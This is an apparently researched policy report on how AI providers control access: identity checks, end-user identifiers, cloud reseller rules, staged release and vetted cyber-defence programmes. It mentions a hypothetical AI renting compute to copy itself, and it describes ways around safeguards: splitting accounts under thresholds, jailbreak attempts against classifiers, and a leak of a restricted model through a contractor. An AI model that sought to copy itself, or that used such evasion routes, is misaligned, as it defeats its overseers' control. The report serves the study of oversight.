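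GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours. An attacker who got the same performance from a deployed model would finish long before a monthly correction, and possibly before anyone had reviewed an alert. The paper acknowledges that its argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm, and it leaves fast-moving threats as an open problem. For those threats, the developer would need evidence of how often its checks block a request before the model answers, because a user banned later would still have the answer.

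## Identity checks, and who counts as the customer

A ban works only if the provider recognises the banned person when they come back. AI companies have several ways to check who a customer is, all known as "know your customer" (KYC) checks, after the rules that banks follow. The term covers four separate questions: whether someone controls the account, whether they are a particular person or registered company, who owns that company, and what they want the model for. A provider that answers one of these learns little about the others. Someone can use a stolen credit card to control an account under a false name, or show a genuine passport and lie about their plans.

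### Control of an account

AWS asks anyone opening an account for an email address, a payment method and a phone number, to which it sends a code. These steps show that the person signing up has access to the inbox, payment method and phone, but not who they are. An API key shows even less about who is sending a request, since an employee, a contractor or a thief could use it.

Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information* describes a check that the company makes "on rare occasions", after suspicious activity in a billing account. Google may ask for a photo ID and an image of the payment card or a bank statement, and may suspend the account if these don't arrive in time. The check is meant to establish whether the customer is entitled to use the card, so it mainly protects against payment fraud, even though it involves an identity document.

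### Legal identity

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes the original system, in which a government-issued ID unlocked advanced models and extra capabilities. The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, include two checks, and a product may require either or both. For identity verification, a person photographs an original government ID and sometimes takes a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, photocopies and driving licences stored on a phone. For business verification, an organisation gives its legal name and address and, on request, a tax or registration number, official documents and evidence that the applicant has authority to act for it. OpenAI may check the answers against official records and carry out "compliance or risk screening".

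Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and someone who attempts more may lose access. This makes a ban harder to evade, because a banned customer can get another email address and card in an afternoon but needs another person's ID to pass the identity check again.

Anthropic asks for much the same things. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic may ask for verification when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, or during what it calls "routine platform integrity checks". An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images.

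Anthropic also uses the check after it becomes suspicious of a user. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) covers a policy that took effect on 8 July and allows the company to request an ID, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. An Anthropic spokesperson said the policy applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Passing the check helps these users keep the access they already had.

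The cloud companies' requirements depend partly on local law. According to AWS's *Manage accounts in India*, Indian cybersecurity regulations require the company to validate a customer's identity before giving access to any service. In the ordinary AWS sign-up, the identity check is a code sent to the customer's phone. An answer on Google's developer forum, *Google Cloud Billing Verification (Company Account)*, describes a similar process for Indian companies, which need business papers, such as a certificate of incorporation, and the personal ID of an authorised representative. These checks apply to the whole cloud account, so a company that only rents storage goes through them too.

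### Ownership and location

Providers also exclude customers by region. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted in 2025, and it accepts identity documents only from countries and territories on its list. A company can get around a location rule by opening a subsidiary elsewhere, so in September 2025 Anthropic added a rule about ownership. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

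Suppose three companies based in China each own 20% of a firm in Singapore. Together they own 60%, so the firm is excluded. If a single Chinese shareholder owned 40% and chose the board, the firm would be below the 50% line but might still be excluded by the broader wording about control. To apply the rule, Anthropic has to know who the shareholders are, but its published list of what an organisation must provide doesn't include them. It could use the registration number to look the firm up in a public register, but not every register names owners.

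Banks have a stricter standard and look for a company's "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control it. The US Treasury's definition covers anyone who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. Software can do much of this work. *Verifying a Business with Claude*, a post from Didit, which sells identity checks, describes a process that starts a separate check for each owner above a threshold the client chooses. Didit's business verification starts at $2.

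### Intended use

Anthropic requires Amazon Bedrock to ask new customers how they plan to use Anthropic's models. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, the form covers the company's name, website and industry, whether the users will be inside or outside the company, and the intended use, in up to 8,192 characters. AWS grants access immediately after the customer submits the form, so nobody can have read the answers first. Other accounts in the same AWS organisation inherit the approval, and customers who reach the models through one technical route don't have to fill in the form.

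A form like this doesn't stop someone who is willing to lie, but it creates a record. If a customer declares that it summarises contracts and then spends a week scanning networks for weaknesses, the provider has grounds to ask questions. Google's process was once slower. *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*, a forum answer written when an earlier generation of Claude was current, explains that Google passed the form's information to Anthropic, which reviewed each request.

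Anthropic still reviews stated uses when the risks are higher. In September 2026 the software company Fintable published an approval email from Anthropic, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). Anthropic had adjusted its safeguards to allow the cybersecurity work Fintable described in its application, including basic penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). The approval covered a single Anthropic organisation, and a team that uses several must apply for each.

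### A proposal for companies that rent out chips

The best-known proposal for KYC in AI concerned compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips on which developers train models, rather than users of models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) wanted the US government to impose KYC on these providers. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals, arguing that renting gives the United States more control than selling does, because a provider can see how much computation a customer uses and can turn it off.

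The scheme would start with a threshold of total operations, initially near the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Compute providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could estimate a customer's operations from the bill without looking at any data. They would set warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached it without having passed the checks.

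These checks would go well beyond what AI companies ask of their API customers. The provider would collect proof of incorporation and lists of directors, senior managers and board members. It would record each beneficial owner's name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and ID number, and check the answers against government registers. It would also ask what the computation was for and, where relevant, investigate anyone the customer sublet computing power to.

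After that, the provider would keep records and watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training from a customer that had said it would run a finished model. It would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include names on sanctions lists, strong links to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or requests for far more computation than leading models need. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would enforce the scheme with fines and could order a provider to cut a customer off.

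Egan and Heim expected the burden to be small. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million, and few customers spend that much. They also expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or at or above it. In a footnote, they consider the possibility of an AI model trying to rent computing power for itself, perhaps to make copies of itself. Requiring every customer to be a real legal entity would hinder this.

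Egan and Heim acknowledged that a developer could stay under the threshold by dividing a project among several accounts or providers. Providers could detect this by comparing customer lists, but American competition law might prohibit such comparisons. Egan and Heim suggested official guidance on the law, along with cryptographic methods that reveal only the names two lists have in common. They also acknowledged that a customer's purpose would be hard to verify, because cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data, and some have designed systems that make doing so technically impossible. A provider would have to infer the purpose from information such as the number of chips and how they are connected.

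### From rented clusters to small requests

Egan and Heim left inference out of their proposal. Ansari argues that the same companies could do the same job for inference, but that the practical details differ and nobody has worked them out. Training customers are few, large and easy to identify, whereas API customers send huge numbers of small requests, often generated by software.

A usage threshold set at 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for training, would apply to almost no customers. Suppose a model performs 200 billion operations per token and costs $2 per million tokens. A customer would have to process 50 trillion tokens, at a cost of $100 million, to reach the threshold. Spending that much at the monthly ceiling of OpenAI's Grow tier would take more than 40 years. By comparison, the simulated attack on a company network in the previous section cost $168.

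Lowering the threshold creates a different problem, because a provider would then have too many customers to check without software. Egan and Heim relied on the large gap between ordinary customers and those training frontier models, and on the fact that anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team. API customers can spend from a few dollars to hundreds of thousands a month, and most can open an account without speaking to anyone. A threshold low enough to include a $168 attack would also include a great many small businesses.

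Some companies link identity checks to volume. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of developers' safety policies, quotes Nvidia's plan to perform KYC screening "for users with high output needs". Like a cap on volume, this screening would miss someone who needs only a few answers. To cover that person, the check has to depend on which capability they ask for.

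A customer's purpose is easier to check for inference than for training. A company that rents out chips may never see what a customer does with them, but an API provider receives every prompt and produces every answer. The provider can compare the customer's declared purpose with their actual use, as far as its data retention agreements allow.

Ansari found that all four large providers in his survey already identify account holders and can trace their requests, but he distinguishes this from the full know-your-customer (KYC) checks that regulators require. He also tested each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as developer and end user. He rated account identity and tracing adequate against two of the 12, partly adequate against two, inadequate against two and not applicable to the other six.

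### When the customer serves other people

The checks described so far apply to the account holder. If that customer is a business with its own users, the provider may have verified the company's documents and owners without knowing anything about those users.

| Intermediary | Who can know the end user | Who can stop that one person | Whose rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | The company that rents the model, if it has users of its own | That company | The cloud platform's and the model developer's |
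| Router | The router, or the app that sends it requests | The router or app; the provider if it receives an identifier | The router's and those of the provider it chooses |
| App | The app | The app; the provider if it receives an identifier | The app's, plus any terms it passes on |

End-user identifiers, such as the safety identifiers that OpenAI recommends, close part of this gap. Suppose an app with 20,000 users sends a million requests a day, and one user sends 200 of them, 40 of which ask for help with a crime. Without identifiers, the provider sees a problem in 0.004% of one account's traffic, whereas with them it can see that the 40 requests make up 20% of those sent under a single identifier.

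The app can create the code by hashing the user's email address, a calculation that always turns the same address into the same code and is hard to reverse. If every app used the same calculation, a provider could recognise one person across several apps. An app can prevent this by adding its own secret to the calculation, which improves privacy but makes enforcement harder. In either case the app can keep the list that connects codes to people, so an investigator who starts with the provider would have to go to the app to identify the user.

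A provider can trust user identifiers only as far as it trusts the app developer who assigns them. A dishonest developer could invent identifiers to make one heavy user look like a hundred light ones. The provider can't easily detect this, so its main protection is to check the app and hold the developer responsible for the app's traffic.

Users who reach a model through a router may, in turn, not know who the provider is. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) examines Ox Alpha, a free model that appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026 with no named vendor. Data retention terms vary by provider and channel, so users who don't know whose model they're using can't know all the rules for their data.

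### Two sets of rules on Google's cloud

A user on a cloud platform generally knows who made the model, but has to follow two companies' rules. Suppose the contract app from the first section runs on Google Cloud and uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Google classes this model as "Advanced AI", so an administrator at the software company must first accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which allows Google to store prompts and answers outside the customer's account and review them for misuse. Anthropic separately requires the customer to share this data with Anthropic.

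Anthropic can also exclude a customer that Google accepts. According to Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models*, Anthropic prohibits certain resellers from selling its products. If one of these resellers manages the software company's Google billing account, the company can't turn on Claude, although it can still use the rest of Google Cloud.

When a lawyer pastes in a contract, the request has to comply with Google's acceptable use policies and Anthropic's commercial terms. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* explains that both Google and the model's developer run automated tools on the logged data. If a tool flags something, Google's staff may read the prompt and contact the software company. If the problem continues or is severe, Google may suspend the company's access to its AI platform or to all of Google Cloud. Google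 monitors for breaches of Anthropic's terms as well as its own, and can act on either.

Google's enforcement carries more weight than Anthropic's would alone, because Google can take away the software company's website and databases as well as the model if they run on the same cloud. The threat gives the company a strong reason to supervise its users, but one lawyer's behaviour could in principle lead Google to shut down an unrelated part of the business.

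The rules also depend on the model. Every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos counts as "Advanced AI", as do OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. Newer versions of Claude Opus and Sonnet count only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Google has a separate arrangement for one of its own models, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Under that arrangement, the logs stay in the customer's environment, and Google's staff don't review prompts from customers that have a master agreement with the company.

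When a lawyer uses an app that runs Claude through Google Cloud, neither Google nor Anthropic knows who the lawyer is. Google Cloud's guide to Anthropic's models advises customers to keep 30 days of prompts and answers so that they can track misuse by their own users. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock* recommends the same to customers there, and notes that turning on these logs gives neither AWS nor Anthropic access to the content. Both Google and Anthropic thus leave it to the customer running the app to work out who did what.

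Contracts can extend a developer's rules to people who aren't its direct customers. An authorised reseller of Google Cloud must impose equivalent duties on customers that have no direct agreement with Google, and must give Google the right to enforce them. App makers also pass on developers' rules. *Generative AI*, the terms of the business software company IPsoft, requires its customers to follow any applicable terms from Google and Anthropic. A user several contracts away from a developer can therefore be bound by its rules, even though the developer doesn't know the user exists.

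### Privacy, exclusion and cost

Identity checks connect a name to a record of what someone asked an AI model. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, points out that people use these models as therapists or close friends, and may reveal things they would never want linked to a verified identity. Face images are sensitive too, because people can't change their faces if their face templates are stolen. Geudens argues in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* that compulsory checks create stores of data that attract thieves. He cites the theft of data on about 1.2 million people in Flanders from a contractor for municipal recycling centres. That case shows the danger of keeping so many records in one place, but the contractor wasn't running identity checks for an AI company.

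Anthropic addresses this by keeping the images apart from the conversations. Persona stores them, Anthropic can view them there when it needs to, such as during an appeal, and neither company may use them for marketing. Someone who broke into Anthropic's systems shouldn't find the images, but thieves could still target Persona. BlueDot's answer, to check fewer people, is better. Someone talking about their marriage doesn't need a model that can design a virus, so if providers asked for ID only before giving access to dangerous capabilities, most private conversations would never involve it. But a security researcher who passed such a check would still have their name attached to everything else they did on that account.

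The checks also exclude honest people. In *Unable to complete AWS customer verification*, a post on an AWS forum, someone in India asks for help because their only document is an Aadhaar card, the national identity card. Someone replied that Aadhaar alone was probably insufficient, and that AWS asks for a tax card, voter card, driving licence or passport. The answer on Google's forum lists Aadhaar as acceptable, so the same person might pass Google's check and fail AWS's.

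An applicant may fail verification even with the right document. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer reports that OpenAI's system first indicated success, then rejected them with no chance to retry, which kept them from using GPT-5 through the API. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it gives no further details about a decision.

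Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that several Russian passport holders living abroad said Anthropic suspended their accounts after they submitted their documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, where Anthropic sells its services. Nobody has confirmed that nationality was the reason, and Anthropic's published rules don't exclude Russian citizens. But users who receive no explanation can't tell whether a policy, an error or a false alarm caused the suspension, so they can't easily get it corrected.

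OpenAI tells people it rejects that they keep the access they already had. This is reasonable when the check covers a few sensitive features, but much less so when it covers the company's main model. Accepting more kinds of document helps, and OpenAI takes residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which some migrants have when they lack a local passport. Having a person review failed cases also helps. Anthropic allows several attempts, then offers a form for contacting its staff, and has a separate appeal for banned accounts. People with no government document would still need another way to qualify, such as an employer or university that vouches for them.

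For small developers, the fee for an identity check matters less than the time and paperwork. Didit's starting price of $2 is 40% of the $5 that brings a customer into OpenAI's lowest paid tier, but only 0.4% of the $500 for the highest. A large company has a legal department and registration documents, while a freelancer may have no registered business. A freelancer who runs separate organisations for two clients can complete OpenAI's identity check for only one of them.

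Egan and Heim solved this problem for training by setting the threshold so high that only rich companies would reach it. Exempting customers who spend little wouldn't be safe for inference, given the $168 attack, so a provider has to spare small developers in other ways. It can accept different evidence, as AWS does when it lets students and individual developers give a personal portfolio or GitHub profile in place of a company website. It can also leave ordinary capabilities open and ask for proof of identity and purpose only for the dangerous ones. BlueDot adds that a provider could drop these checks and open a capability to everyone once society has adapted to it.

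## Staged releases and access for vetted users

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI built their release plans for their strongest models around checks on who may use a dangerous capability. The idea goes back at least to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user that prevents harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and stops the user from removing the controls by modifying or copying the system.

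The controls on use can be software, such as a filter on the model's answers, or procedures, such as vetting customers and turning some away. Developers prevent modification mostly by keeping the weights on their own machines, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A customer who only sends requests can't do that but could still attempt distillation, which is partly why Shevlane suggests quotas on requests.

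His case for this arrangement is that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the file, which the developer can't take back once people have it. Publishing only part of the file works badly. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could either get no text at all or find substitute code online and get everything.

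Staged release and vetted access both use such a channel. In a staged release, some users get a model before others. With vetted access, users who pass a check get something that others don't, and this difference may be permanent. A developer can do either without the other, but most of the 2026 releases combined them.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with smaller versions because it thought they were less useful for writing fake news. Shevlane doesn't count this as structured access, because OpenAI couldn't control a version once people had downloaded it, and the smaller versions were also worse at harmless tasks. With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the model and let approved customers use it through an API. It allowed some uses (such as extracting keywords), banned others (such as spam) and judged the rest case by case. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane points out that a developer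 who provides access this way can withdraw it if serious harm appears only after release.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. The model could also write exploits, which are working methods of attacking a system through a flaw.

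Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners: AWS, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their systems with simulated attacks. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It promised a public report within 90 days.

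Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports the first results. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. By late May, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious ones. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, but only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, as high or critical. These rates are good for automated bug-hunting, but each usable report still requires a lot of human checking.

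In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, this meant that an attack might affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access.

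### A general release with a weaker model behind it

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing partners on the same day. The difference is Fable's classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or for signs of distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

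The API refuses flagged requests by default, and the response identifies the classifier responsible, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The customer's software can then send the request to Opus 4.8.

A false alarm is less of a problem when it switches the user to another model than when it leads to a refusal, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to flag more requests. At launch it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, and accepted that many of them were harmless.

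Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to the weaker one on about 8% of the tasks in its set of ten tests. Despite these low averages, a molecular biologist would have got the weaker model most of the time.

Before the launch, an outside bug bounty that paid people to look for weaknesses in the classifiers produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. But AISI made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic concedes that it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

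The fallback to Opus 4.8 leaves some hacking ability in place. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks when the classifiers work. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, while Opus 4.8 finished 16.6%. By that measure, the fallback removes a little over half of the capability, so Opus 4.8's own safeguards have to deal with the rest.

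Part of the release schedule depended on computing capacity rather than safety. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its paid subscriptions only until 22 June, and planned to charge subscribers extra for it after that until it had enough capacity.

### Programmes for verified defenders

Security professionals often need answers that these classifiers block. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the cyber safeguards for them and has had three tiers since 6 October 2026. *Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the terms.

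| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
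| Specialized Access | High-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Every tier includes Mythos models, and existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. An independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport can now apply for defensive use of a model stronger than the one Anthropic reserved for about 50 organisations in April.

Anthropic asks applicants for more evidence when the access carries more risk. Applicants for Defense Access prove their identity and describe their work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic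 reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Applicants must also state that their own security is adequate, since an attacker who steals a vetted customer's key bypasses the vetting. Red Team Access requires background checks, devices under the organisation's control and, where an organisation uses keys, replacement of those keys at least every seven days. Anthropic relies on the organisation's own statements for much of this. It monitors use and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

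Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to serve clients has to apply again for each service, and its clients may not send prompts to the model. Anthropic had taken the same approach in August, when it began to offer the results of Mythos 5's work to customers who had no access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that users who receive only a patch or a security alert have little opportunity to steer the model towards an attack. A list of flaws would still help someone who submitted another company's code, so the customer's right to scan the code matters as much as the limits on output.

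OpenAI opened its programme to more people earlier. OpenAI says the first version, Trusted Access for Cyber, came with $10 million in credits for defensive research. In May 2026 it launched Daybreak, which CyberScoop described as a more open, though still gated, alternative to Anthropic's approach. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the system that screens requests to OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models that are trained for security work and refuse less often.

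For the riskiest work, at least, whether a model completes a request depends much more on its training than on the screening system. OpenAI reports that in a test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login check, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the screening on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue therefore gives users only slightly more help with such work, while Red gives them far more and needs correspondingly better vetting.

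By September, Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, about ten times the number of organisations in Glasswing after its June expansion. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access, aimed first at US water systems, electric grids, local governments and other defenders with small budgets. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires hardware security keys for individual accounts. It says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect the extra checks to prevent all misuse.

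Both companies run separate programmes for biology, so passing a company's cyber check doesn't give a customer access to its help with viruses. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations that want to use its general models for legitimate life science to describe themselves and their proposed work. Eligible organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements can apply for OpenAI's specialised model, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI also pays for trusted developers to use that model for work such as detecting epidemics early. In June Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on.

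### The argument for a head start

Anthropic and OpenAI defend these programmes with much the same argument. AI makes it easier to find and exploit flaws in software, so the people who maintain it should get the strongest models first and fix what they can before attackers catch up. This works if the capability is new, if defenders can turn the extra time into fixes, if the vetted group doesn't leak, and if no rival releases an equally capable model first.

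The evidence that the capability was new is much stronger for exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its closest competitor, was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some early comparisons found the two models equal, but Epoch AI attributes this partly to tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks too easy to separate them. AISI also judged Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models.

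Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's review partly supports him. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing had also paid for much extra searching. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

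Defenders could therefore have started much of this work with models already on sale. Mythos Preview probably gave them a more reliable list, with fewer false alarms and better estimates of severity. That is still valuable, because people have to check every entry before anyone can fix it.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them, especially in open-source software. Anthropic's count for 22 May, which Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, was 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 projects, of which 97 had known patches. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws disclosed to 680 projects, of which 629 had been patched. The share with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled to 4,458.

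In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count. Most disclosures were still within the customary 90 days before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day period no longer explains much, because even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws disclosed by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have lacked a known fix more than five months later. Silent fixes may account for part of the gap, but nobody outside the projects can tell how much.

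Schneier complained that Anthropic withheld the details and asked the public to trust it. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before users have the patch would put them at risk, and it now publishes findings once the disclosure period ends. The security company VulnCheck examined those records and found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. It also calculated that Anthropic had told maintainers about less than 10% of its findings. The delay uses up maintainers' head start before they know about the flaw.

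Companies that own their code have done better at fixing flaws, which Anthropic attributes largely to open source's dependence on volunteers. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws within weeks, and business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 in the first three weeks of Anthropic's code-scanning product, though patches protect only the users who install them. Opus 4.7 was on general sale, so those 2,100 patches are evidence for giving software owners good tools, not for restricting the best model.

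### Leaks and rival models

Mythos Preview's restrictions failed at least once within about two weeks. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had been using the model since its release, helped by a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used it for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. According to this account, no Glasswing partner was responsible, which suggests that a developer has to vet its suppliers as carefully as its customers. The group had not obtained the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

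Admitting more organisations makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 39% with 50 organisations, 87% with 200, and nearly 100% with 2,000. A programme large enough to protect most defenders can't depend on perfect secrecy, so it needs monitoring that catches misuse by people who already have access.

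Rivals also caught up quickly. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about three months later, on 3 September. It was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Daybreak organisations got it first, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would follow "in the coming days".

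This doesn't defeat the argument entirely, because OpenAI released Astra with safeguards and kept the strongest cyber functions for trusted testers. An equally capable open-weight model would threaten the argument more, because its users could remove any safeguards. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the US think tank IAPS, estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, and AISI's tests found a similar lag for open models. Counting seven months from Mythos Preview's announcement gives early November 2026 as the date when an open model would match it. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so open models that trailed the trend by seven months would match it only in June 2027. The date may well fall between the two, or earlier if progress has sped up. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling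 every 4.7 months, and the next models it tested exceeded that pace.

Between May and November, maintainers are known to have patched about three open-source flaws a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the flaws already reported to them. The head start has helped large companies with security staff but has been far too short for volunteers. More money for the people who review and write patches would probably help open-source software more than a few extra months of restricted access.

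### Who gets protected first

A developer that restricts access to a model also decides who can use it for defence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has made AI companies a new centre of power in the security industry, where advantage used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. Competitors left off the list could not use the model, regardless of the quality of their work.

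Part of the reply is that people outside the vetted group also benefit. When a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who could never have qualified for access. This justifies starting with the maintainers of common software, but it is a weaker defence of early access for banks or security vendors, because much of the benefit stays with them and their customers.

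OpenAI says it uses objective criteria and strong identity checks to make access more democratic, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Anthropic's published tiers move in the same direction and are a clear improvement on its hand-picked list of partners. But criteria such as accreditation and certificates favour established firms. Rejected applicants to Anthropic's programme can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic again makes the decision.

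Shevlane anticipated the objection in 2022 and doubted that open release would solve it. Giving everyone a copy of a model lets each person use it as they like, but it gives nobody a say in how others use it. A widely available tool also doesn't always help the weak most. Handcuffs, for example, are easy to get but mainly help the police. He proposed that the developer keep control of the channel while a government or a neutral third party sets the rules for admission. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be ideal for running large security projects like Glasswing. Under the rules it published in October, Anthropic still decides who gets access, and the US government is involved only at the highest tier.

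## Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers test a developer's model and the developer's claims about it, whereas a company in OpenAI's Daybreak programme uses a model to test its own network. The developer controls this check on its own work, because it can choose the researchers, decide how much they see, and close the account of someone whose findings are unwelcome.

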